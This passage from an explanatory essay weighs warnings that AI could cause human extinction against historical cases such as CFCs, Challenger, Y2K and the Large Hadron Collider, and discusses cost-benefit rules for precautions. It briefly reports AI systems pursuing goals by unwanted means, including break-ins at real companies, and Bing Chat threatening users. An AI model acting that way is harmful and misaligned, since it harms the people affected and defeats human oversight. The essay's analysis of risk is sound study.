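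Accuracy about capabilities bears mainly on the first of the warning's four claims, that developers will soon build systems far more capable than people. If the listener who gave each claim a 32% chance raises the first to 80% because of this record, her estimate of extinction rises only from about 1% to about 2.6%. The record is much less encouraging on whether institutions will step in. *AI 2027* and Epoch AI's forecasters were both more accurate about what models could do than about how the public would react. The reactions of governments and the public may determine whether anyone stops a dangerous system in time.

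Waiting will not settle the question either. Suppose one forecaster says there is a 10% chance of extinction by 2036, a sceptic says 0.1%, and everyone is still alive in 2036. The first forecaster gave survival a 90% chance and the sceptic gave it 99.9%, so the result favours the sceptic by only 1.11 to 1. A listener who had trusted them equally should now trust the sceptic about 53% to 47%. The Olympiad medal was much stronger evidence of who understood the pace of AI. Survival would count heavily only against someone who had been nearly sure of disaster. If the first forecaster had said 99%, the result would favour the sceptic by about 100 to 1.

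## What became of earlier warnings about technologies

Sceptics often answer warnings about AI by listing earlier alarms that came to nothing, while people who fear AI list disasters that somebody foresaw and nobody prevented. Both lists are accurate, so neither is enough to show whether the warnings about AI will prove right.

### Warnings that came true

On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a scientific meeting in Leicester that anyone who looked to the transformation of atoms for power was talking "moonshine". He had good reason to say so, because although physicists could release energy by firing particles at nuclei, so few hit their target that the process used far more energy than it produced. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, read about the speech and soon thought of a way round the objection. If a nucleus hit by one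 neutron gave off two, those two could hit further nuclei, and the reaction would sustain itself.

Leo Szilard patented the idea of a nuclear chain reaction in 1934, saw that it could lead to a bomb, and assigned the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. Few colleagues took much notice, and he could not find an element that would sustain the reaction. He had almost given up by December 1938, when chemists in Berlin split uranium. Physicists soon showed that splitting uranium releases more neutrons. Szilard asked them to stop publishing such results, but a group in Paris refused. In August 1939 he persuaded Albert Einstein to warn President Roosevelt that Germany might build a bomb, and the American government eventually responded by building one.

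The warning about chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators and aerosol sprays, took 13 years to produce a treaty. In June 1974 the chemists Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina calculated that CFCs would drift into the stratosphere and break up in ultraviolet light. Each chlorine atom released could destroy up to 100,000 molecules of ozone, which protects living things from that light. The Los Angeles Times' 1988 profile of Rowland, *Ozone Warning*, mentions that neither man had a background in atmospheric chemistry and that both first assumed they had made a huge error.

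Manufacturers called the theory speculative, said nobody had found any damage, and suggested volcanoes would explain any ozone loss. The president of one aerosol company suggested the KGB was behind the criticism. *Du Pont*, a critical case study of the largest producer, reports that the company's chairman called the theory "a science fiction tale" in 1975. Many scientists were also wary. New Statesman (2012) reports that almost no university chemistry department invited Rowland to speak for nearly a decade, and that James Lovelock, whose measurements had prompted the research, called for a "bit of British caution".

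The United States banned CFCs in nearly all aerosols in 1978, but world production soon rose again. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and in 1987 governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve CFC consumption by the end of the century. In March 1988 NASA reported that ozone over the United States had fallen 2.3% since 1969, and DuPont promised to stop making CFCs. Governments later tightened the treaty. The World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* projects that ozone over Antarctica will return to its 1980 level around 2066.

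On the evening of 27 January 1986, the day before the space shuttle Challenger was due to launch, Roger Boisjoly and his fellow engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA to delay. Unusually cold weather was forecast, and they feared that rubber seals in the boosters would stiffen and let hot gas escape. NASA's managers objected that the data did not prove this, since gas had also leaked past a seal on a warm day. Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch the next morning, killing all seven people on board.

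The essay *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares this episode with the warnings about AI. It points out that the engineers had no large statistical trials either, and argues that the two cases differ only in degree. But the difference is large, because Boisjoly had examined damaged seals from earlier flights, whereas nobody has examined a superintelligence.

### Alarms that no disaster followed

Paul Ehrlich, a Stanford biologist, opened *The Population Bomb* (1968) by declaring that the battle to feed humanity was over. He predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s despite any crash programmes. Economists such as Julian Simon answered that scarcity raises prices, which leads people to find substitutes and better methods. Governments rejected Ehrlich's harshest proposals, such as ending food aid to countries he considered beyond help. Plant breeders were already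 developing high-yield wheat and rice when the book appeared, and harvests in India and elsewhere rose sharply. Famines in the 1970s killed millions of people, far fewer than Ehrlich had predicted.

Ehrlich's defenders say that the new crops averted a real danger. They may be right about the danger, but his forecast was still wrong, because he had said that no such programme could succeed.

In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten other biologists warned about their own research on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments because they feared that bacteria carrying genes from tumour viruses, or genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, might escape from a laboratory and infect people. Researchers largely complied. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed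 to resume most of the work, with stricter precautions for experiments they judged riskier.

Two Nobel laureates, Joshua Lederberg and James Watson, opposed strict rules at Asilomar, although Watson had signed the letter. They thought the rules would delay useful research to guard against hypothetical dangers. Later safety experiments were reassuring, the US government began to relax its rules in 1979, and the technique has caused no known epidemic. Most biologists now think the original fears were exaggerated, but nobody can know what would have happened without the precautions.

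In 2008, CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, was about to switch on the Large Hadron Collider. A few critics feared that its collisions would produce a microscopic black hole that would swallow the earth, or a "strangelet", a clump of exotic matter that would convert everything it touched into more of itself. CERN's physicists replied that cosmic rays cause more violent collisions all the time, and that the Moon and stars have survived them. A federal court in Hawaii dismissed a lawsuit over the collider for lack of jurisdiction, without judging the physics. The collider has produced high-energy collisions since 2010 without harming anyone.

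The table adds the year 2000 computer problem to these six cases.

| | Danger real | Danger absent or much smaller than feared |
|---|---|---|
| Warning largely heeded | CFCs; year 2000 problem (disputed) | Recombinant DNA (disputed) |
| Warning largely ignored | Atomic energy, until 1939; Challenger | *The Population Bomb* (disputed); Large Hadron Collider |

Of the three warnings that were heeded, only the one about CFCs is undisputed, and governments agreed to the CFC treaty only after scientists had found a hole in the ozone layer. When people act before any damage appears, they can't see what would have happened otherwise, which would be the best evidence of whether they needed to act.

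### The year 2000 problem

In the 1960s and 1970s many programmers saved expensive memory by storing only the last two digits of each year, so a computer could mistake 2000 for 1900. In the 1990s consultants and governments warned that payrolls, power supplies and air traffic control might fail, and a few people expected the end of civilisation. Americans spent about $100 billion on repairs, and some estimates of world spending reached $500 billion. 1 January 2000 passed almost without incident. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, lists delayed Medicare payments, double-billing by some credit card companies and trouble with a spy satellite system.

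The committee concluded that the spending had been necessary. Quiggin, an economist who had publicly doubted the warnings in 1999, disagreed. In *The Y2K scare* (2005), he argues that most of the money was wasted. Either view could explain why few problems occurred when the date changed to 2000, so he looks at places that did little to prepare.

Quiggin's main example is Italy. Its official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and its head estimated that only a fifth of Italians thought the problem was serious. A British task force advised travellers to avoid the country. Yet Italy had no serious failures, and neither did the many small American businesses that had made no repairs. Quiggin infers that most organisations could have waited to see what broke and then repaired it, a policy known as "fix on failure".

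Defenders of the repairs deny that Italy did so little. Goodwin, in *Was Y2K a costly non-event?*, reports that the figure people quoted for Italian government spending, £1.6 million, covered only the running costs of a coordination office and left out billions that government departments and businesses had spent. The Senate committee adds that countries that started late could use tools others had developed, and that many turned back their computers' clocks or had staff ready to work by hand. The market research company IDC put the worldwide cost of exaggeration at $70 billion. The chairman of New Zealand's readiness commission, quoted by Barton in the *New Zealand Herald*, replied that IDC had relied on countries such as Russia, Bulgaria and Vietnam, which depended much less on technology.

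Quiggin answers that computers were widely used in Italy too, and that a country with older systems should have had more trouble. He adds that if late starters could borrow cheap solutions, Australia should have started late as well. This last point is weaker, because somebody had to develop the solutions first.

By Bayes' rule, how strongly Italy's quiet new year suggests that the Y2K warnings were exaggerated depends on how well Italy had prepared. Suppose an unprepared Italy had an 80% chance of serious failures if the danger was as great as the warnings claimed, and a 5% chance if it was exaggerated. A quiet new year would then be nearly five times as likely if the danger was exaggerated (95% against 20%). But if Italians had repaired their important systems without much publicity, a quiet new year was likely in either case, and the ratio would be close to 1. Choosing between these figures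 requires knowing how much work Italians did, which nobody properly recorded. Quiggin complains that even the American and Australian governments never seriously evaluated their own programmes.

Better evidence was available before 1 January 2000. The consultancy Gartner predicted that 35% of the failures would occur during 1999, when many organisations began their 2000 financial year. Nobody reported a critical system failure that year, so Quiggin thinks the best forecast for 2000 was also zero critical failures. The most frightening predictions concerned embedded chips, the small processors inside lifts, pipelines and power stations. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts expected 2% to 3% of these chips to fail. According to the Senate committee, tests in the last months of 1999 indicated a rate of 0.001%, at least 2,000 times lower.

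But the fault in older business software was real. A manager at Sainsbury's, a British supermarket chain, told Goodwin that its tills would have stopped working without the repairs. The warning was right about the systems that programmers knew well, but badly wrong when people extended it to nearly every device with a chip.

### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

The most ambitious attempt to count false alarms is Hansen and Tickner's chapter *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, in the second volume of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013). The first volume, published in 2001, described only cases in which authorities had ignored a sound warning about a hazard to health or the environment. Its editors invited industry to send examples of needless precaution but received none they considered suitable. Hansen and Tickner tried to fill this gap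 with research first published in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007).

A search of the literature and interviews with experts found 88 cases that someone had called a false alarm. A case counted as a genuine false alarm only if regulators had acted on the suspected risk, for instance with a ban or a warning label, and later evidence showed with "high confidence", meaning at least 67%, that the activity did not pose that risk.

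| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Evidence still uncertain or disputed | 32 | Mobile phones |
| No regulator acted | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk would increase another | 6 | Nitrites in meat |
| Genuine false alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

The other three genuine false alarms concerned food irradiation, a disease of American maize and the swine flu of 1976. Twelve soldiers in New Jersey had caught a new strain of influenza, and one died. The strain resembled the 1918 virus, and its appearance fitted several theories about when the next epidemic was due. President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole population. Only about 40 million of 200 million Americans had received the vaccine when the programme ended, and the epidemic never came. The swine flu case is much easier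 to judge than the year 2000 problem because the other 160 million people stayed well without the vaccine.

Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is misplaced. Critics object to their criteria for calling a risk "real". Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, says they applied the label when nobody had demonstrated any harm, for example by treating deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as facts and statistical associations as causes. He argues that even a non-existent risk could meet such criteria. The 28 risks they classed as real do include monosodium glutamate, a flavouring that American food regulators generally recognise as safe.

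The definition also keeps the number of false alarms low. The claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism was false and led British parents to refuse the vaccine, but it does not count because no regulator acted on it. If all 32 uncertain cases proved harmless, the number of false alarms would rise from 4 to 36, or 41% of the list. Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that other researchers might sort the cases differently. They also suggest that regulators act on few false alarms because they demand so much evidence first. If so, the low total is weak evidence of what would happen if regulators acted sooner.

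A bigger problem is that people cite "4 out of 88" as the rate at which warnings prove false, when the 88 are accusations of false alarm, many of them from a few books by critics of regulation. One of these books listed the destruction of the ozone layer as a false alarm. The study shows that these critics were often wrong or premature, but it does not measure what share of all warnings were sound.

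### Why there is no simple base rate

The share of past warnings about new technologies that proved false could serve as a prior for judging warnings about AI. The closest thing to such a count comes from the sociologist Allan Mazur, who examined 31 public controversies about technology and health from 1948 to 1971. *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of his book in Resources, reports that he judged 18 warnings valid and 13 mistaken. That false alarm rate of 42% is about nine times the 4.5% that people derive from the study of the 88.

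Even Mazur's list includes only warnings that became public controversies, and most warnings never do. Historians seldom hear of a scare that fades within a week, or of a fault that an engineer points out and her company repairs. The famous cases are usually famous because of a disaster or an embarrassment. Three of the seven warnings in this section were clearly right, but a sceptic and a safety researcher could each choose seven others to get whatever proportion they wanted.

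A warning that people heed in time looks afterwards like a false alarm, so a count of past warnings understates how many were right and gives people unwarranted reason to doubt the next one. Someone who expects this can make the opposite mistake and credit precautions whenever nothing goes wrong. Quiggin noticed that officials who recommended full Y2K repairs could never be proved wrong, because they could credit the repairs if nothing failed, whereas those who recommended waiting would have taken the blame for any failure.

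The listener also has to decide which past warnings resemble the one about AI. Predictions that everyone would die have all failed so far, which favours the sceptics, but nobody would be left to count a correct one. Cases in which engineers warned their own managers about a product include Challenger, where the engineers were right. Scientists' predictions of worldwide catastrophe include both Ehrlich's warning of mass famine, which was wrong, and Rowland's warning about the ozone layer, which was right. To choose among these groups, she needs some view of how AI works and what it might do, but she wanted the base rate because she had no such view.

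### When the estimate itself may be wrong

People who dismiss a danger sometimes give it a probability so small that no further thought seems necessary. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) recalls a talk about the collider in which the CERN physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10<sup>-40</sup>, which is a decimal point followed by 39 zeros and a 1. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that a listener should never adopt such a number as her own. It is the probability of a catastrophe *if the argument behind it is sound*, and arguments are sometimes unsound. If X is the catastrophe and A is the soundness of the argument, then:

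P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a safety report puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that the report contains a serious flaw and, if it does, a one in a thousand chance that the catastrophe will happen. Multiplying these gives a one in a million chance that the report is seriously flawed and the catastrophe happens. Her total estimate should be just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

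One chance in a thousand is probably too small an allowance for error. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if every paper received the scrutiny that leading journals apply. Physicists make serious mistakes too. In 1954 American weapon designers expected a bomb called Castle Bravo to yield 4 to 8 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had overlooked a reaction in one form of lithium.

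The safety case for an earlier American collider also contained an error. Physicists had put the risk from strangelets below two in a billion per year, partly because the earth and stars had survived natural collisions for so long. The collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out the error. Observers can exist only where their planet has survived, so they would see a long history of survival even in a universe where planets are often destroyed. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this and arrived at an even lower risk, which supported the physicists' conclusion.

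Doubt can lower a moderate estimate as often as it raises it, but an estimate of one in a billion has almost no room to fall. One objection to this reasoning is that it would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that no known mechanism connects pencils with catastrophe, so *not* dropping the pencil is just as likely to cause one.

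A more serious difficulty is that the answer depends on P(X | not A), which they admit nobody knows how to estimate. Most mistakes in a paper about black holes would not mean that black holes will destroy the planet. If the listener in the example had put this probability at one in a billion, her final estimate would have stayed at one in a billion. The formula shows that the risk could differ from the physicists' estimate, but not that the collider was dangerous.

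Independent arguments are the best remedy. Mangano and Steven Giddings argued in 2008 that accepted physics implies that any microscopic black hole would evaporate at once. They then showed that if this were wrong, cosmic rays would have created dangerous black holes inside certain dense stars, yet astronomers can still see those stars. The earth would be in danger only if both arguments failed.

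Applied to AI, the formula is a problem for anyone whose confidence rests on a single argument, such as the claim that a text prediction model could never do serious harm. Suppose a sceptic relies on this argument to put the risk of extinction at one in a million. A listener who sees a 5% chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1% chance of extinction if it is, should put the risk at about 0.05%, or 500 times the sceptic's figure. The superforecasters' low forecasts may not need the same adjustment, because they may already include the forecasters' doubts about their own reasoning.

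The same correction applies to extreme pessimism. It would lower Roman Yampolskiy's estimate from 99% to about 94%, raising the chance of survival from 1% to about 6%. Evan Hubinger's estimate of 10% would hardly change.

### What the sound warnings had in common

Mazur found that valid warnings usually differed from mistaken ones from the start. They more often reached the press through ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution than through officials or campaigners, and they more often appeared when no other health scares were in the news. The amount of publicity did not distinguish valid warnings from mistaken ones. Jacob Coxon's warning does poorly on the first two signs, since he gave it on social media to a public already angry about data centres. But these signs have notable exceptions. Rachel Carson wrote *Silent Spring*, her 1962 book warning about the pesticide DDT,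 as a citizen rather than as a research scientist, and soon after a false alarm about cranberries.

Neither eminence nor sincerity separated the sound warnings from the unsound. Rutherford knew more about nuclei than anyone alive, while Rowland and Molina were newcomers to their subject. Boisjoly and Berg both spoke against their own professional interests, but Boisjoly was right and Berg's fears were probably exaggerated. Honest specialists may also misjudge a risk because of the problems they usually see. An essay in Communications of the ACM suggests that computer experts overestimated the year 2000 problem because clients called them in only when something had gone badly wrong. Safety researchers who routinely provoke models into misbehaviour could easily acquire the same bias.

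A more useful sign was a mechanism that others could check, together with small-scale evidence that grew stronger as they examined it. Committees of the US National Academy of Sciences confirmed the chemistry of ozone loss, and later measurements found the loss itself. Boisjoly had damaged seals as evidence. In the weaker cases, closer examination made the danger look smaller. Tests of embedded chips found few faults, experiments with altered bacteria were reassuring, and cosmic rays had already produced collisions like those planned for the collider. Seven cases are few, though, and such a pattern is easy to find when one already knows how they ended.

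The warning about AI has this feature in part. Researchers described in advance how a system might pursue its goal by means nobody wanted, and models have since done so, first in experiments and then in the summer's break-ins at real companies. This supports the claim that advanced systems will be hard to control. The further claim that such a system would kill everyone has no comparable support. Its defenders have not set out a mechanism that specialists in disease or war have checked and accepted, and there is no small-scale version to study. In this respect it resembles the fears about embedded chips. Programmers knew of a real fault in systems they understood, and people feared the same fault in systems that programmers had hardly examined.

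But AI sceptics have no evidence comparable to cosmic rays, because there are no superintelligences in nature to observe. A sceptic who says that no existing model could wipe out humanity is in much the same position as Rutherford, who was right about every process known in 1933. For the next five years Szilard's mechanism lacked one part, and a well-informed physicist could reasonably have doubted that he would ever find it.

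## Deciding what to do when specialists disagree

After Leo Szilard's warning about an atomic bomb in 1939, President Roosevelt's government began by spending $6,000 on experiments. That was sensible even if the bomb would probably never work, just as it is sensible to insure a house that probably won't burn down.

People can also believe in a danger and decide to accept it. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, an essay on particle colliders, points out that the benefits of an experiment may justify a risk but can never show that the risk is negligible. How likely AI is to kill everyone and what to do about it are separate questions, and a listener can make progress on what to do while specialists still disagree about the probability.

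### A rule for comparing precautions

Let p be the probability of the disaster if nobody takes a certain precaution, r the share of that risk the precaution removes, L the loss if the disaster happens, and C the cost of the precaution. It is worth taking if:

p × r × L > C

The left side is the expected benefit. Suppose L is $8,000 trillion, which values each of the 8 billion people now alive at $1 million and counts nothing else. Suppose p is either 0.4%, close to the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 in the 2022 tournament, or 3%, the AI experts' median. Two imaginary measures could reduce the risk. The cheap one costs $0.11 trillion, about a thousandth of annual world output, and removes a tenth of the risk. The expensive one costs $55 trillion, about half of annual world output, and removes half of the risk.

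| | Cheap measure | Expensive measure |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $0.11 trillion | $55 trillion |
| Expected benefit if p is 0.4% | $3.2 trillion | $16 trillion |
| Expected benefit if p is 3% | $24 trillion | $120 trillion |
| Lowest p at which it is worth taking | 0.014% | 1.4% |

The cheap measure passes on both estimates, and the expensive one passes only on the higher. A superforecaster and an AI expert who disagree only about p should therefore both support the cheap measure, and they need to settle their disagreement only if someone proposes the expensive one. Someone who accepts Evan Hubinger's 10% should make the same two choices as someone who accepts 3%. In an email that Marcus quoted, Aryeh Englander, a doctoral researcher who models AI risk, argued that people only really care about such a probability as it relates to specific decisions.

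Clancy (2023), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, found the same pattern in the policy question of whether to speed up science when doing so also brings dangerous inventions sooner. He estimated that the tournament's specialists implied a yearly risk of death 20 times as high as the superforecasters did, but both figures were low enough for faster science to be worthwhile. For extinction risk, the gap was 140-fold, and the answer depended on which group he believed and how much he valued the distant future.

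### The value of the loss and the effect of the precaution

People who argue about p often overlook how uncertain the other terms are. The American judge Richard Posner once valued the loss of humanity at $600 trillion, partly by assuming that a life is worth less when the risk to it is very small. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) rejects that assumption and suggests $5 million a life, or $40,000 trillion for today's population. The cheap measure passes in every case. The expensive one fails on Posner's figure even if p is 3%, but passes at $5 million a life even if p is 0.4%.

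The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, applies similar reasoning to the United States. American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they set safety rules, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 a person, more than the country produces per person in a year. Jones compares this with Covid-19, which had a death rate of about 0.3% and led Americans to give up nearly 4% of a year's output. He then multiplies three cautious guesses about AI:

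- the risk of extinction is 1%
- the rest of an average American's life is worth 180 times a year's consumption
- spending 1% more on prevention lowers the risk by 0.01% of its size

Jones estimates that the best level of spending to reduce AI risk is about 1.8% of national output, without placing any value on future generations. According to Gilson (2026), who described the work for Stanford, Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions, and the best level averaged slightly more than 8% of output. In about a third of the simulations it was zero, because the risk was negligible or the spending achieved too little.

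The share of the risk that a measure would remove, r, matters more than the average of the specialists' probabilities. Nobody has measured how much extinction risk a dollar of safety research removes, so r is at least as uncertain as p. Even at the lower probability, the cheap measure would be worth taking if it removed only a third of 1% of the risk, so it can be justified even if r is greatly overestimated. The expensive measure would have to remove at least 23% of the risk, even at the higher probability. A safety researcher who proposes something that costly needs to show both that the danger is real and that the measure would work.

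### Tiny probabilities of enormous losses

A common objection is that such a rule would justify anything, because a large enough loss outweighs any sacrifice, however improbable the loss is. Blaise Pascal argued that it is rational to act as if God exists, since a believer risks little and may gain heaven. In a modern version called Pascal's mugging, which *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) credits to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom, a stranger threatens you with an enormous punishment unless you hand over some money. You are almost certain that he is lying. But if the punishment is terrible enough, multiplying it by the tiny chance that he isn't gives an expected loss greater than the money, so under the rule you should pay.

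If the loss is finite, the rule doesn't justify unlimited spending on a tiny risk. If the chance of extinction were one in a million, removing the whole risk would be worth at most $8 billion on the $8,000 trillion figure. The problem arises when L includes everyone who might ever live. *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014) goes further and treats permanent ruin as an infinite harm, which no finite benefit can outweigh. That makes the rule useless, because stopping AI also carries some chance of ruin. For instance, a more advanced AI might have prevented a deadly pandemic. Both options then have an infinite expected loss, so a listener cannot use the rule to choose between them.

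Tarsney (2018), in *Exceeding Expectations*, offers a way to keep the ordinary uses of the rule without paying the mugger. He would require people to prefer one option to another only if it is at least as likely to reach any given level of value, and more likely to reach some levels. Because everyone is very unsure how good the world will turn out to be, this weaker requirement agrees with the multiplication in most everyday cases, but it does not require anyone to act on sufficiently small probabilities of extreme outcomes.

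The Pascal's mugging objection is weak against the estimates in dispute. The superforecasters' figure of about 0.4% is slightly higher than the Covid death rate Jones uses, and few people thought Covid was a case of Pascal's mugging. It is a good objection to a campaigner who says that a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction would justify stopping AI.

### Are the probabilities too unreliable to use?

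In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a doubter in only three ways. She can count similar past events, as car insurers do, but nothing similar to extinction by AI has happened. She can calculate from a trusted theory, as astronomers partly do for asteroids, but there is no such theory of AI. She can also offer her own judgement, but estimates made this way, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers", differ by factors of a hundred or more.

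Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good track record doesn't show that a forecaster's estimates of rare dangers are reliable, because scoring hardly penalises people who exaggerate such dangers. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of everything, except that one never gives an estimate below 1%. Using the Brier score to identify the worse forecaster would take about a trillion forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a democratic state that restricts people's freedom owes them an explanation they could reasonably accept, and that a guess by experts that the risk is 3% is not one. They want governments to reject limits on AI development and choose policies that would be helpful on balance even if the risk were negligible.

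One reader replied beneath the essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, the two authors cannot know that restricting AI is unnecessary or that it would probably increase the risk, though they claim both. In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, Hickman (2024), who works for the forecasting site Metaculus, defends using probabilities for rare and unique events. According to a summary attached to her essay, numbers also let people track who has been accurate about AI's progress.

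A stronger reply is that a government cannot avoid the question by refusing to give a number. If it accepts the other figures in the example but rejects the cheap measure, it is acting as if p were below 0.014%, less than a twenty-fifth of the superforecasters' median. Narayanan and Kapoor's test has this effect. A precaution whose only benefit is to reduce extinction risk cannot help if that risk is negligible, so their test would reject the cheap measure even though its expected benefit is 29 times its cost on the lower estimate.

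They are right, though, that nobody should treat 0.4% or 3% as a measurement. A policymaker can instead check whether a proposal passes across the whole range of serious estimates, without relying on any one of them. Their argument about democracy is also strongest when the decision depends on which estimate is used. A government that spent half a year's world output because of a 3% estimate, when other careful forecasters said 0.4%, would owe the public a much better reason.

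Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, suggests asking specialists for more than one number. If you have seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank, you might reasonably put the chance of rolling a star at one in three. But you know only that between one and four of the six sides have a star. Lohn would have policymakers ask separately how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and how strong it is against one. An expert who says 25% may have solid evidence for that 25% and solid evidence against the other 75%, or almost no evidence either way. The cheap measure is justified in both cases, but in the second, the policymaker has much more to gain from seeking further evidence before committing to the expensive one.

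### Waiting for better evidence

Many sceptics want governments to wait for evidence before restricting AI, while Jacob Coxon, on the other side of the debate, wants companies to wait before building more powerful systems. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the governments' problem the "evidence dilemma". Acting too early can entrench rules that don't work, and waiting for conclusive data can leave people exposed to serious harm.

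Suppose a government thinks 0.4% and 3% are equally likely to be right. Taking the expensive measure now would gain it $65 trillion on balance if the answer is 3% and lose it $39 trillion if the answer is 0.4%, an average gain of $13 trillion. If a year of cheap research would reveal the answer, the government could wait and take the measure only if the answer was 3%, which would raise the average gain to $32.5 trillion. But this assumes that the measure would work as well a year later. If the delay cut the share of risk the measure removes from 50% to less than about 34%, the government would do better to act now.

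It also assumes the research would settle the matter. Participants in the 2022 tournament were paid to argue for months, and few changed their minds. No experiment tests the risk of extinction directly. Research is more likely to answer narrower questions, such as whether developers can reliably detect a model that deceives them.

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, model the choice between learning about a technology by using it more and learning by letting time pass. More use produces evidence sooner but may be impossible to reverse, while waiting postpones the benefits. They consider a regulator who doesn't know what a company knows and suspects that it ignores harm to others. They prove that this regulator gets the best worst-case result by capping how fast the technology can grow and adjusting the cap as evidence arrives. The cap does no damage when the company chooses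 to go more slowly, since going slowly keeps open the option of stopping. The model has only one company and one regulator, so it doesn't account for developers in other countries, whom one country's speed limit would not bind.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) concludes that gradual adoption is the best policy when society can learn about the risks over time. If the damage would grow in proportion to the productivity gains, a more powerful technology calls for slower adoption. This contradicts the common view that a country should hurry because so much is at stake.

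Waiting for more evidence helps only if someone is collecting it. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) point out that companies decide what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report explaining what went wrong when its Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023. They also compare the demand for more proof to the debate over tobacco, when a cancer doctor told the US Congress in 1965 that it should do nothing without "reasonably positive evidence". The resemblance is a reason to check who is asking for delay and why, but it doesn't prove bad faith. Asking for evidence can be reasonable, as it was when people claimed that a particle collider would destroy the earth.

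They propose starting with rules that produce evidence, such as duties to document and report. These rules cost little and would improve later estimates of both p and r. California has moved partly in this direction. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024, saying that regulation must rest on empirical evidence. The following year, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) counted simulations, deliberate attempts to make systems fail, and the history of other industries as evidence, so officials would not have to wait for harm to occur.

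Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says that precautions taken on limited evidence are more likely to backfire, but that waiting for conclusive evidence is not viable when the harm would be severe. The company is working on some dangers now and deferring others until it knows more about the relevant capabilities. It expects to see the deferred dangers coming, provided that safety research speeds up alongside everything else. Hubinger complains that this research is not clearly on track.

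### When a precaution adds to the danger

A precaution can create its own risks. The American government stopped its 1976 swine flu vaccinations after some recipients developed a paralysing disorder. A pause in AI development might let a less careful developer take the lead, or might let chips accumulate and make progress more sudden when the pause ended.

In the rule, r should therefore be the share of the risk that a measure removes minus any it adds. If the cheap measure removed 10% but added 12% by driving development to countries with weaker rules, r would be −2%. No estimate of p could then justify the measure, and a higher p would make it more harmful. Safety researchers sometimes answer doubts about a policy by stressing how great the danger is, but this doesn't address the objection that the policy increases the danger. Sceptics who predict that a policy will backfire also need evidence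 for their forecast.

### What a false alarm costs

If the danger turns out not to be real, people will have gone without AI's benefits during the delay. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, stresses that about 170,000 people die every day, many from diseases that a superintelligence might cure. That is about 62 million deaths a year. If a one-year delay prevented AI from saving even 1% of those people, about 620,000 more people would die. Those deaths belong in C, although nobody knows whether 1% is too high or too low.

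Fear of regulation can also reduce innovation before any rule takes effect. Gans (2024) cites a study which found that patenting of medical implants fell by 35% after manufacturers faced a possible extension of their legal liability. Some of the devices that were never developed would have helped patients, though others might have injured them.

People whose warnings seem to fail lose some credibility. If humanity survives to 2036, this will hardly count against a researcher who gave extinction a 10% chance, but many people will remember only that he said AI might kill everyone and was wrong. They may then ignore him, or other safety researchers, when a more dangerous system appears. Researchers can limit this damage by stating probabilities and dates, and by saying beforehand what would make them less worried. Sceptics who had promised that AI was harmless would also lose credibility after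 a serious disaster that people survived, and would have trouble reassuring anyone even about technologies that really were harmless.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Shortly after Coxon resigned, Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk joined the calls for a slowdown. In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, an essay for The Intercept, Lennard (2026) calls the timing suspicious because opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing across party lines. Whatever the executives believe, she writes, talk of existential risk is "a highly convenient way" to avoid addressing harms that AI already causes. A 2023 editorial in the journal Nature, which *Big Bang, Low Bar* criticises, made a similar complaint. It contrasted existential risk with "actual risks", which assumes that extinction isn't one.

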